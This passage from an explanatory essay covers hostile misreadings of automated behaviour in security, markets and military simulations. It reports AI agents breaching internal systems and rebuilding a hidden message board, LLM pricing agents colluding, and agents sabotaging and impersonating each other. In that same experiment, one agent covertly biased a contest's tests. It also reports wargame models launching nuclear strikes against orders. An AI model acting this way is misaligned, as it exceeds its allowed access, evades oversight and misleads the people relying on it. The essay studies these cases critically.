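In July 2026, an overload led OpenAI to discover that its AI agents had breached its own systems. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* reports the account that two OpenAI researchers gave at a security conference. The company had begun testing an internal research model on 7 May. Within a day, a model stuck on a cybersecurity task found that it could write files to Artifactory, a store of software packages connected to the test environment, and left a note there for other agents. More agents added notes, and they came to use the store as a message board for sharing discoveries, including security flaws in Artifactory itself. One of the flaws gave them administrator privileges.

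OpenAI learned of this only after the agents overloaded Artifactory in early July and caused an outage. Its investigation uncovered the break-in. By 6 July it had cleared the message board and fixed the flaw. It believed the problem was over and resumed training, but two days later the agents rebuilt the board by a different method. They went on to break into Hugging Face.

A company that dismissed the outage as harmless congestion would have missed an intrusion that had been going on for weeks. The overload didn't show whether the agents had broken any rules, but it gave OpenAI's staff a reason to find out. Unlike the clinic's contractor, OpenAI owned both the agents and the overloaded service, so its staff could investigate what the agents had been doing.

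### Chips, power and data centres

States compete for advanced chips, electricity and the data centres that need both. Companies do the buying, but agents create part of the demand. GitHub, for example, planned for thirty times its existing capacity in response to a flood of code. If fifty companies in one country made similar plans, each could justify its own to shareholders. But a rival government would see the national total and might well mistake it for a national strategy because, as Jervis described, people tend to see others' behaviour as more coordinated than it is.

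A rival country could not rule out a threat by inspecting the hardware, because chips that answer customers' questions can also train a model for cyberattacks. Even with proof that the companies only want to make money, the rival could still be afraid, because one of them might build a system that gave its own country a decisive military advantage.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, bases a theory of deterrence on this fear. They argue that a state has strong reasons to stop a rival from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. A rival that kept control of such a system could dominate everyone else, and if it lost control, everyone might suffer. States can already sabotage AI projects, so the three authors expect a standoff, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the Cold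 War's mutual assured destruction. Each government would expect its rivals to stop any bid for dominance, so none would attempt one.

According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), this theory relies on covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical strikes, backed by the threat of further escalation. The paper grants that mutual deterrence would prevent a race by slowing both sides down, which is a considerable advantage if the race itself is dangerous.

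Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) differs most from nuclear deterrence in what a government has to interpret. In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate for an attack, whereas under MAIM it would act before any attack, based on what it believed a data centre was for. A government could therefore mistake a commercial build-up for a bid for dominance and sabotage it without provocation.

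The danger depends on how much harm a mistake would do, as it does when a site owner decides whether to block a visitor. If M is now the harm from ignoring a real bid for dominance and F is the harm from acting against a harmless project, the same rule favours acting when the probability of a real bid exceeds F/(M + F). For a small act of sabotage that delays a company by a month, F might be a hundredth of M, so a government could justify it at a probability of about 1%. That makes sabotage of innocent projects likely, though each mistake would do fairly little harm. For a missile strike that risked war, F might be as large as M, so the probability would have to exceed 50%.

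*Against racing to AGI* argues that AI projects might become so resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage that deterrence would rest on the threat of missile strikes alone, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. Companies also have innocent reasons to strengthen their defences. OpenAI tightened the security around its tests after its agents broke out of them, and any laboratory would want to protect its models from theft. A rival government might still see stronger defences as preparation for a bid for dominance, which would create a security dilemma.

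Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang deny that they are calling for attacks on other countries' data centres. They point out that analysts who described nuclear deterrence during the Cold War were not recommending nuclear war, and they argue that MAIM could discourage dangerous projects without escalation if states maintain it carefully. This is a better reply to the charge of warmongering than to the worry about mistakes. To reduce the risk of mistakes and limit the damage, they suggest that states agree in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let others see what happens inside them. The last suggestion matters most here, because a government that could check what a data centre was doing would not have to guess from its size. But a state that feared sabotage might not want to show its rivals where everything was.

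### What a build-up reveals about goals

A government would want more computing power whether it aimed to cure cancer or to conquer its neighbours. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, applied this reasoning to advanced AI systems, arguing that more resources would probably help such a system whatever its ultimate goal. Bostrom called this the instrumental convergence thesis.

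For example, an agent might be able to turn left, which leads to one outcome, or right, which leads to a choice of three. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one it wants, it will turn right three times out of four. An observer who sees it turn right can rule out only one of its four possible goals. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind, for agents that pursue their goals perfectly.

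On this argument, acquiring resources is weak evidence of hostility. Suppose that 99% of states seeking dominance would build large data centres, and so would 95% of states with peaceful aims. The likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, so seeing a state build them should hardly change a rival's mind. Not building them would be far more informative. Only 1% of states seeking dominance would hold back, compared with 5% of peaceful ones, so holding back would multiply the odds that a state is peaceful by five. But few peaceful states are likely to send that signal, because they would have to give up something useful.

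Weak evidence of hostility is not evidence of good intentions, so a rival that was already suspicious has no reason to relax. Taking resources can also harm others whatever the goal. If one company buys all the available chips, a hospital that needed some goes without. Omohundro and Bostrom worried about this more than about malice, because a powerful AI system might take resources that people need while pursuing an unrelated goal.

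The argument also does not prove that any actual agent will try to accumulate resources. It assumes an agent that plans ahead, has a goal that more resources would advance, and can get them by giving up less than it would gain. Many agents do not meet these conditions. An assistant that has booked its patient's appointment does not need to load another page, and the agents that Ezaki and colleagues studied sometimes left server capacity unused because they had all chosen the same server.

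## When trading and pricing by algorithms looks like manipulation

Financial regulators have long had to judge sequences of orders in which each order would be lawful on its own. Traders place and cancel orders all day, and a few of them do it to deceive. Software that learns to set prices has added another problem, because sellers' prices can settle at the level a cartel would set, even though nobody has agreed to anything.

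### Spoofing and layering

Most exchanges keep an order book, which lists offers to buy (bids) and offers to sell (asks) at each price. An order stays in the book until somebody trades against it or its owner cancels it. Traders watch the book because many bids and few asks suggest the price is about to rise.

In spoofing, a trader places an order they intend to cancel, hoping it will move the price in favour of a real order on the other side. Layering means placing several such orders at different prices, so that the false demand looks broader. *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) describes orders that appear at several price levels within milliseconds and vanish once other traders have reacted. Such manipulation is hard to detect because it uses real trades and looks legal.

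Surveillance software cannot see intent, so it measures things that tend to accompany it. It can check how long orders last, how far they sit from the best price, and whether the trader cancels them just after trading on the other side. It can also track the imbalance of the book:

imbalance = (B − S)/(B + S)

B is the number of shares people are bidding for near the current price, and S is the number on offer. The result is 0 when B and S are equal and approaches 1 when nearly all the orders are to buy.

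### One sequence with two explanations

Suppose that the best bid for a share is $100.00 and the best ask is $100.02, with 4,000 shares on each side of the book. One trading firm's computer then does the following:

| Time | What the firm does |
|---|---|
| 0 milliseconds | Offers to sell 500 shares at $100.02 |
| 5 milliseconds | Bids for 2,000 shares at each of $99.99, $99.98 and $99.97 |
| 400 milliseconds | Sells its 500 shares to another trader at $100.02 |
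| 420 milliseconds | Cancels all three bids |

The firm's orders raise the imbalance from 0 to 0.38, and its cancellations bring it back to 0. A spoofer would do the same to sell at $100.02 instead of $100.00. This would earn an extra $10, so it would be worth doing only if the firm repeated it many times.

A market maker might also do exactly this. Market makers offer to buy and sell all day and earn the small difference between the two prices. One running low on a stock would bid for more shares than it offered to sell. If someone bought the 500 shares it was offering, it might conclude that the price was rising and cancel its bids to place higher ones.

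The firm's next orders are the best clue in the order book. A market maker that was already short and has just sold another 500 shares needs to buy, so it should place new bids close to the new price almost at once. A spoofer has no use for new bids at that point. If it later wants to buy, it may place large asks and one small bid, reversing the first sequence. It would also help to see how the firm responds when sellers lower their prices towards the large bids, because a genuine buyer would let the bids trade, while a spoofer would cancel them first.

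The surveillance desk has to look at enough sequences, including those that do not fit the pattern. Pegden, Haas and Leonard (2024) warn in *Order and Trade Data Analysis in Recent Spoofing Investigations* that inferring intent from a pattern is sound only if it is clear which sample the pattern came from and what the rest of the trading looked like. If the firm placed 10,000 groups of bids and the desk picked out the 50 that the firm cancelled right after a sale, those 50 would look damning whatever the firm was doing. The other 9,950 might show bids that stayed in place and often traded.

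Evidence from outside the order book can settle whether a trading pattern was manipulation. The firm's program may contain a rule that cancels large orders whenever they are about to trade, or a trader may have written to a colleague about a plan to manipulate the market. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be its instructions and any reasoning it wrote down.

### How much intent matters

In US futures markets, spoofing means bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) explained in 2013 that spoofing requires more than recklessness, so accidental or negligent trading does not qualify. A trader may cancel in good faith, for example after an order has partly traded. An industry association had noted that traders sometimes order more than they need to be sure of covering a risk, then cancel the rest.

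Some firms asked the CFTC to exempt any order that somebody could have traded against, however briefly, or any order that had partly traded. The CFTC declined to excuse an order automatically because it had partly traded. It said it would weigh the market context, the trader's pattern of activity and how the orders traded, but that a single instance could break the law if the trader had the necessary intent. A pattern of activity can therefore be evidence of the offence, but the offence does not require one.

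The Market Abuse Regulation (European Union, 2024) puts more weight on effects. An order can count as manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price. The trader can avoid liability by showing that they had legitimate reasons for the order and that it followed a market practice a regulator has formally accepted. The regulation specifically covers algorithmic orders and cancellations that have such effects and that overload the order book or make genuine orders harder to identify.

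Intent still matters in EU practice. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026) describe layering and spoofing as placing multiple or large orders on one side of the book, often away from the best price, that help a trade on the other side. The trader then removes the orders, which they had "no intention" of executing. The same revision lets authorities measure signs of manipulation over periods longer or shorter than a day, and describes this as particularly relevant to algorithmic trading. A sequence lasting 420 milliseconds would barely show in a day's totals. The revision took effect on 5 August 2026, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Delegated regulations on disclosures and trading under MAR published in OJ*.

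The difference between the two approaches matters for software that learns. Suppose a firm tells an agent only to make money, and the agent discovers that placing and cancelling large bids is profitable. A US regulator would have to show that somebody intended to cancel the bids, which might be hard if nobody at the firm had noticed what the agent was doing. An EU regulator could begin with the misleading signal and ask the firm to justify it.

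An EU surveillance desk can act before resolving any of this, because exchanges and trading firms must report without delay any orders they reasonably suspect could be manipulation. The desk's false alarms therefore go to a regulator, who can question the firm while the market maker in the example can go on trading. The clinic's contractor had nobody to report to and could only block the visitors or let them in.

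### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-known case of automated orders adding up to something alarming happened in the market for E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 of them, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in share prices. The press soon identified the company as Waddell & Reed. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale finished.

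Fast trading firms bought many of the contracts at first, then began selling them, largely to each other. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The official report compared this to a game of hot potato.

Passing the same contracts back and forth also made the selling program sell faster. If traders exchange 1,000 contracts once, a program that sells 9% of volume sells 90. If they pass those 1,000 contracts around ten times, the volume is 10,000 and the program sells 900, even though no new buyers have arrived. Each sale by the program followed its rule, and each sale by a trading firm was a normal way to get rid of risk, so checking orders one at a time would have found nothing to stop.

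The E-mini fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. An automatic safeguard then paused trading for five seconds, after which the price steadied and began to recover. The Dow Jones index was also down by nearly 1,000 points at one point that day, and a few shares traded for a penny. Early theories included a typing error and a cyberattack.

In their joint report that September, US futures and securities regulators concluded that the large sale had set off the crash when investors were already worried about European debt, and that the fast traders' reactions had made it worse. CME Group, which runs the exchange, objected that the sale made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and that more than half of it happened while prices were recovering.

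Academics have disagreed about the fast traders too. Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, found that these firms traded much the same way during the crash as on the preceding days. That suggests they did not set out to push the market down, but trading that is harmless on a calm day can still make a crash worse. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara argued in 2011 that trading had been unusually dangerous for market makers for hours before the crash. Andersen and Bondarenko (2014) replied that the measure behind this claim peaked only afterward.

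In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, US prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. They alleged that his program had kept several large sell orders a little above the market price and moved them whenever the price moved. On the day of the crash, by their account, these orders made up at least a fifth of all sell orders in the book, and Sarao had switched the program off shortly before the steepest fall. The prosecutors also had evidence from outside the order book, since he had asked for software that would cancel an order if the market came close to it. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement.

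His guilty plea did not settle what caused the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2017), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, examined the order book and found it highly unlikely that his spoofing was the cause. They blamed the large sale, the way the program carried it out, and the state of the market. If they are right, most of the damage came from orders that nobody meant to be harmful, and anyone who declared at 2.45 that the market was under attack would have been wrong about the main cause. But a manipulator had been working in the same market minutes earlier, and the official report did not mention spoofing, so even a careful investigation that finds an innocent explanation can miss manipulation.

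### Why high prices can last without an agreement

A manipulated order book usually returns to normal within seconds, but prices that are too high can last for years. Economists study the problem with a model called Bertrand competition, in which rival firms set prices in repeated rounds and customers respond. They compare the resulting prices with the competitive price, at which no firm could earn more in that round by changing its own price, and the monopoly price, which a single owner of all the firms would choose.

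Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, use a version with two firms selling similar but not identical products that cost 1 to make. Working through their demand formula shows why a firm might keep its price high:

| Prices charged | Profit per round |
|---|---|
| Both firms charge the competitive price, 1.47 | 22.3 each |
| Both firms charge the monopoly price, 1.92 | 33.7 each |
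| One firm cuts to 1.66 while the other stays at 1.92 | 41.2 for the firm that cuts |

The firm that cuts its price gains about 7 in that round. If its rival responds with a price war and both prices fall to 1.47, the firm loses about 11 each round compared with staying at 1.92, so a single round of retaliation outweighs the gain. Two firms that understand this can both stay at 1.92 without communicating, and their customers pay about 30% more than they would at 1.47.

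The best-known demonstration with software is *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020). It used Q-learning, in which a program tries different prices and keeps a running estimate of how much each will earn in the long run. Two such programs, with no instruction to cooperate, typically captured most of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. When the experimenters forced one program to cut its price, the other cut too, and both then gradually returned to the higher price. But the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, which would take centuries at one price change a day.

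Language models need no such training. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds and instructed them to maximise long-run profit. Each agent received both firms' recent prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next turn, but the agents could not message each other. Across 42 runs, prices typically settled above the competitive level, and the result held in later tests with GPT-5.2.

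Small changes in the wording of the instructions made a large difference. In half the runs, the instructions repeated the importance of profit, and the firms earned close to what a monopoly would. In the other half, the instructions included a note that a lower price usually sells more, and prices were lower, though still above the competitive level. A manager could write either version without thinking about rivals.

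Fish and colleagues also tested why the agents kept prices up. They rewound runs to an earlier round, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the agent choose again. It then set substantially higher prices. So what the agents wrote about price wars was at least part of the cause, and an investigator who could read such notes would learn something about why prices stayed high that a list of prices doesn't show.

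Firms can also avoid competing by specialising in different products. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language-model agents that chose how much of several products to make divided the market between them. A regulator might notice this more easily than a high price, but firms also specialise for innocent reasons, such as being better at making one product.

Trading programs can do something similar. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated speculators who traded by Q-learning and found that, without any agreement, they could earn more than competition would allow. Sometimes the programs held back from aggressive trading because it would set off retaliation. In other conditions, they held back because they had all learned from bad early results to be too cautious. Other investors would lose out in both cases,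 but the programs were responding to a threat only in the first.

In all these simulations the combined effect was harmful, because somebody paid more or earned less than they would have under competition. A regulator would be right to call the prices too high, but wrong to infer that the firms had met in secret.

### How far the result carries over to real markets

Some pricing programs end up with low prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a harsher market in which the products are identical and the cheaper firm wins every customer. They paired seven standard learning methods in all 28 possible combinations and ran each for ten million rounds. In 25 of the 28, prices ended close to cost.

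Language models did not follow this rule reliably. Two agents could keep prices high when each saw the raw price history, including its rival's prices, and chose a price every round. When the agents worked from summaries and revised their plans only every 25 rounds, competition drove prices down towards cost. Mixed pairs could fall into a cycle in which one agent set a high price and the other repeatedly undercut it slightly, so both stayed above cost. Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditors of such a system have to examine how a firm has deployed the model, as well as the model and its instructions.

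The second arrangement is also much cheaper to run because the firm calls the model only once every 25 rounds. A shop selling low-value goods might therefore choose this more competitive design just to save money.

Evidence from real firms is more limited than evidence from simulations, but it points the same way. Assad and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations, many of which appear to have adopted pricing software from 2017. Where two or three stations competed locally, profit margins rose only if all of them had adopted it. Fish and colleagues cite research showing that markups grew faster at American firms that adopted AI pricing, and report that Delta and Virgin Atlantic have begun using generative AI pricing tools. None of this proves that language models are raising air fares, since a firm may earn more with better software simply because it understands its customers better.

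Firms that do not know what their software is doing cannot expect much sympathy. Fish and colleagues report that Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official responsible for criminal antitrust enforcement, said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance".

### Anthropic's pricing game

In August 2026 Anthropic published a similar experiment with more sellers. It placed three to eight agents in a Bertrand game, gave them the same wholesale price, and told each to maximise its own profit. In runs where the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round one told the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

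The messages recorded an agreement between the agents, so nobody would need statistics to interpret them. People running competing shops would be in serious trouble if they had written the same messages. The agents' steps were therefore not benign, even though a shop could lawfully have charged each price taken alone.

Anthropic then removed every direct channel between the agents. They still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public board where they listed their goods, and Anthropic describes this as collusion too.

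Matching prices are weaker evidence of collusion than they seem, because they are about as probable under competition. Sellers of identical goods who compete fiercely also end up charging the same price, since anyone who charges more sells nothing. The gap between the price and the wholesale cost distinguishes competition from collusion. If the wholesale price is 10, customers are getting an excellent deal when every agent charges 10.01, but probably not when every agent charges 15.

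Anthropic does not report the prices or the number of runs for this game, so it is hard to say how much the imaginary customers lost. The agents with a private channel had agreed not to compete, which would have harmed customers if they kept to the agreement. For the agents without one, a regulator who relied on matching prices alone might accuse honest competitors, while one who required messages as evidence would clear sellers who were overcharging everybody.

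A regulator could test the sellers by watching how they respond to changes in costs, stock and each other's prices. Competing sellers should pass on most of a fall in the wholesale price, and a seller with stock to clear should cut its price. Sellers who are avoiding a price war would tend to leave prices alone, or respond to one seller's cut with sharp cuts of their own before returning to the old level. Calvano and colleagues used the same idea when they forced one of their programs to cut its price.

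### Traders that act alike

AI traders can also move together without trying to keep prices high. Economists call it herding when investors ignore their own information and copy the crowd. Hansen and Lee (2025), two economists at the US Federal Reserve Board, tested language models for herding in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. They repeated a classic type of experiment in which each trader gets a private hint about what an asset is worth and sees what earlier traders did. The models relied on their own hints more than people do, and herded less. But when explicitly instructed to maximise profit, they could be led to follow the crowd when that was the sensible choice.

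That is reassuring about bubbles but less so about sudden price movements. Agents that don't observe each other will still trade in the same direction if they read the same news and interpret it the same way. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Alejandro Lopez-Lira (2025) simulated a stock market in which language models followed their assigned strategies consistently, and warned that similar instructions could produce correlated trading that makes markets less stable. Using different models may not help much, because their errors also tend to be correlated, and even a slight correlation matters among many agents.

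A crowd of investment assistants could easily look like a spoofer. Suppose 1,000 people's assistants each bid for 10 shares at each of three prices, for a total of 30,000 shares. A few other customers' assistants happen to sell. Just afterward, a company announcement makes the shares less attractive, and all 1,000 assistants cancel their bids within a second. The order book would show layers of demand on one side, sales on the other, and then a mass cancellation.

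To tell whether this was manipulation, the surveillance desk would need to know who gained. If the sellers and the bidders belonged to unrelated customers, the bidders had no reason to help the sellers, and the announcement explains why the bids all disappeared at once. If one firm controlled every account, the desk should be much more suspicious. The desk would also want to look at trading on other days, because innocent bids would often have been filled when there was no news.

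None of these studies shows language-model traders moving a real market together, but regulators are preparing for it. *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a report by the Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, finds that AI amplifies existing risks to market integrity and creates new ones. The AFM expects markets to depend increasingly on how AI models interact, as well as on how firms design them. According to TradeInformer's *Dutch regulator AFM warns AI-driven trading raises manipulation risk, tightens algorithmic oversight*, the AFM also warned that manipulated information can now move markets. A thousand assistants might all act on a false story before anyone checks it, doing far more damage than one investor who believed it.

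In April 2026, the AFM told firms to cover AI in their annual self-assessments of algorithmic trading, following a briefing from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators. The non-binding briefing has a section on AI and also deals with the controls firms apply before an order reaches the market, how they test their algorithms, and what they outsource. A firm can test its own trading agent thoroughly and still not know how many other firms are running agents that will react to the same announcement in the same second.

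## How a hostile reading turns into conflict

A mistaken accusation does little harm if nobody acts on it. It becomes dangerous when the accuser takes a precaution that the other side sees as an attack, because the other side's response will then seem to confirm the accusation.

A conflict at the clinic could start when the contractor sees 96,000 page loads, suspects an attack and blocks the data centres that sent them. The company behind the assistants sees that the website is turning away only its customers, and suspects that the clinic wants to shut out its product. It reroutes the requests through ordinary home internet connections. To the contractor, this looks like an attacker evading the block, which seems far more damning than the page loads did. The contractor blocks whole regions and threatens to sue, which gives the company a grievance to take to its own lawyers.

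Each side provoked the behavior that is its best evidence against the other. Harmless agents also evade blocks, so the evasion is weak evidence of hostility, but the contractor may make the mistake Jervis described and stop seeing the block as a possible cause of the evasion.

Fear can start a fight even without an accusation. When an armed homeowner meets an armed burglar, each would usually prefer that they both walk away. Either may still shoot, because the other might shoot first.

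### When a quarrel dies out and when it grows

In a simple model, whether a quarrel grows or dies out depends on how strongly each side responds to the other. Suppose A makes a move, such as a block or a threat, and B answers with a move b times as large. A then answers with a move a times as large as B's, and so on. Each full exchange multiplies the size of the moves by a × b, so the quarrel dies out if a × b is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British scientist, studied arms races with related equations in the 1930s.

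| A's share (a) | B's share (b) | Size of successive moves, starting with A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 10, 8, 6.4, 5.1, 4.1 | Dies out |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 10, 11, 12.1, 13.3, 14.6 | Grows |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 10, 5, 7.5, 3.8, 5.6 | Dies out |
| 1.5 | 0.8 | 10, 8, 12, 9.6, 14.4 | Grows |

A calm party can therefore end a quarrel with a hot-headed one if it is calm enough. If A returns one and a half times the hostility it receives, B has to return less than two-thirds of what it receives for the quarrel to die down.

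Hostile readings can lead to conflict because each side responds to the move it thinks it saw. Suppose both sides want to calm things down, so each returns only 80% of what it believes it received. If each also sees the other's moves as one and a half times their real size, it returns 120% of what it really received. After ten replies, a move of size 10 has grown to size 62, even though both sides can sincerely claim to have shown restraint.

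The model needs one more term when the parties' goals really conflict, because each then keeps giving the other new cause for complaint. If both return a share k and add a fresh provocation of size g every time, then:

next move = k × last move + g

With k = 0.8 and g = 2, the moves settle at a size of 10. Restraint keeps the conflict from growing, but the conflict continues until somebody removes its cause.

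Speed also matters, because faster replies leave less time to notice what is happening. When each side returns 110% of what it receives, the moves double in size after about seven replies, which takes a week if people answer once a day and seven seconds if programs answer every second. Real opponents are less regular than this. They ignore small slights, lose their tempers or run out of things to do to each other, so the share they return changes as the quarrel goes on.

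### Three agents with one server

Anthropic deliberately produced such a loop in August 2026, after noticing similar behaviour in real use. In each run, three copies of one Claude model had instructions to rewrite the same Python back end of a service on a shared machine, each in a different programming language. The languages were Go, Rust and TypeScript, according to TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war*. No agent knew at the start that the others existed. Anthropic did 120 four-hour runs with each model.

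The three goals were incompatible, although nobody had told any agent to harm another. The agent that replaced the running program with its own Rust version was doing its job. The agent working in Go would find its work gone, restore it, and find it gone again.

Anthropic reports that every model tested quickly assumed the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents then sabotaged each other by disabling accounts and writing programs that repeatedly searched for a rival's software and shut it down. Some of the malicious code could copy itself, and some posed as another agent's work. A copy of Opus 4.6 planned to have its Rust program identify itself as the TypeScript version so that a rival's monitoring program would leave it alone.

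The agents were wrong at first to read the others' actions as hostile, since the others were only following instructions. But the agents acted on this reading, and it soon became right. An agent that looked at the evidence an hour into such a run would have found real sabotage, and it could not have learned by reading the logs more carefully that the conflict began with a misunderstanding. Some agents also impersonated each other, which made it harder to work out who had done what.

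Anthropic sorted the runs into four groups by outcome. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all of them agreed to a settlement. The fourth group was runs that never settled. Mythos 5 reached a truce in about 118 of its 120 runs (98%). Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not settle, and each of these models left dozens of conflicts unresolved after four hours. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled most of their conflicts within two hours.

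The 98% figure is less reassuring than it sounds because it describes only how the runs ended. In some runs, Mythos 5 or its predecessor, Mythos Preview, locked the other agents out before letting them back in and making peace. Anthropic warns that more capable models are not necessarily more cooperative and can use force faster. On a real company's server, a lockout could do a lot of damage before the agent lifted it.

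### What broke the loop

Agents stopped fighting when they worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and were not simply hostile. In many of the successful runs, they left apologies in text files or in the notes attached to code changes. They removed their malicious programs, explained the conflict and asked a human to step in. One copy of Opus 4.8 wrote, "My peers have behaved with integrity," and then admitted that it had behaved badly itself.

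In the model's terms, the agents reduced k when they stopped retaliating, and asking a human to choose a language would reduce g to zero. An apology alone would have left the three agents with incompatible jobs.

Several groups of Mythos 5 agents removed the cause of the conflict another way, by holding a contest to see which language performed best. The losers handed the project to the winner. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and noted that it should not let the others see it doing so. The contest settled the conflict, but the losing agents gave up what their users had asked for. Two of the three users, if they had been real people, might not have expected their software to be in Rust.

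Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told TechRadar that a human developer in the same position would message a colleague, and that the dispute would take days to resolve. The agents had no such cooling-off period. Krell also pointed out that an outsider could start a conflict deliberately by arranging a shared system so that an agent mistakes ordinary conditions for hostility. Most of the specialists TechRadar quoted work for security companies and have an interest in raising alarm, but this risk follows fairly directly from the experiment.

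The experiment made both conflict and reconciliation easier than they might be elsewhere. The agents could lock each other out of the shared machine, which a sensible company would try to prevent. Reconciliation was easier because they were copies of one model and had a common place to leave messages. The clinic's contractor and a thousand assistants have no such place, and probably no one would read an apology left in a web log.

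### Wargames and simulated crises

Evidence about states comes mainly from games, because researchers cannot rerun a real crisis. In a wargame that RAND, an American research organisation, ran with autonomous military systems, the machines' speed led to inadvertent escalation, meaning that players acted deliberately but did not intend to worsen the conflict. RAND concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding the signals humans use to deter each other, especially signals that someone wants to de-escalate. A machine that misses such a signal will keep responding as if the other side had not offered to back down.

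Language models made it possible to simulate the leaders as well. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of a model run eight imaginary countries for 14 turns. They tested five models, now long out of date, ten times in each of three scenarios. The agents could choose among 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and each action raised or lowered an escalation score.

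All five models escalated at first, even in a neutral scenario with no prior attack, where GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. Every model built up its armed forces in every scenario, although disarming would have brought a country benefits such as political stability. In the neutral scenario, GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched no nuclear strikes, and nuclear strikes made up about 0.2% of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose them 7% of the time.

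In one run, the country Purple acquired nuclear weapons, possibly for its own protection. GPT-3.5, which was playing Red, treated this as a threat to Red's security and launched a full nuclear attack to remove it.

Newer models do not reliably avoid the problem. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which 12 later models behaved similarly. Better reasoning did not reduce the risk, and some models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders.

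Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, studied longer crises between two nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games over a total of 329 turns. On each turn, both players announced an intended action and then secretly chose one, which could be different. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are designed for military targets in the area of fighting. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession or surrendering, even when losing.

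Payne also found that the same crisis could escalate or stay calm depending on the players. The table shows three games in which an alliance was at stake. On the scale used, 125 means nuclear signalling, 450 means tactical nuclear use and 850 means a threat of all-out attack.

| Players | Highest level reached | Length of game |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini | 850 | 16 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude | 575 | 19 turns |
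| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | 125 | 40 turns |

This is what the reaction model predicts if GPT-5.2 returns a smaller share than the others. But three games is a small sample, and GPT-5.2's restraint depended on the rules. Its median peak level rose from 175 to 900 when a game had a deadline. A player who is behind on the last turn will lose if it holds back, and its rival has no later turn in which to respond.

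Recognising the risk of a spiral did not reliably prevent one. In one game, Claude wrote that both sides might be misreading defensive preparations as preparations for a first strike, and it de-escalated. In another, it recognised that both sides were in a dangerous spiral but launched a large nuclear campaign because backing down would have made it look weak.

### Do the simulations exaggerate?

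The rules of Payne's game encouraged escalation. The side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won. When a player chose a nuclear-level action, there was also a 5–15% chance that the software would replace it with a more severe one, and only that player knew the change was an accident.

*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique of the study, points out that these accidents could only escalate the conflict and happened 46 times in 21 games. They caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. Both times, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action, and the game ended before it could explain. Real crises have accidents too, and their victims may well misread them, but a fair test would also have included orders that failed to go through.

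The critique also notes that even the most aggressive model chose tactical nuclear strikes or worse in at most 11% of its actions. This is compatible with nuclear use in 95% of games, because an average game had about 31 actions. If each action had an independent 9% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 95% of games of that length would include at least one. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gave the same percentage for threats. That was also correct, since both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of games. Readers could easily confuse these figures.

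A much larger study found far less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models from American and Chinese developers 151 expert-written scenarios. It varied the country and the wording, asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Threatening to use them was more common, at 8–22% depending on the model.

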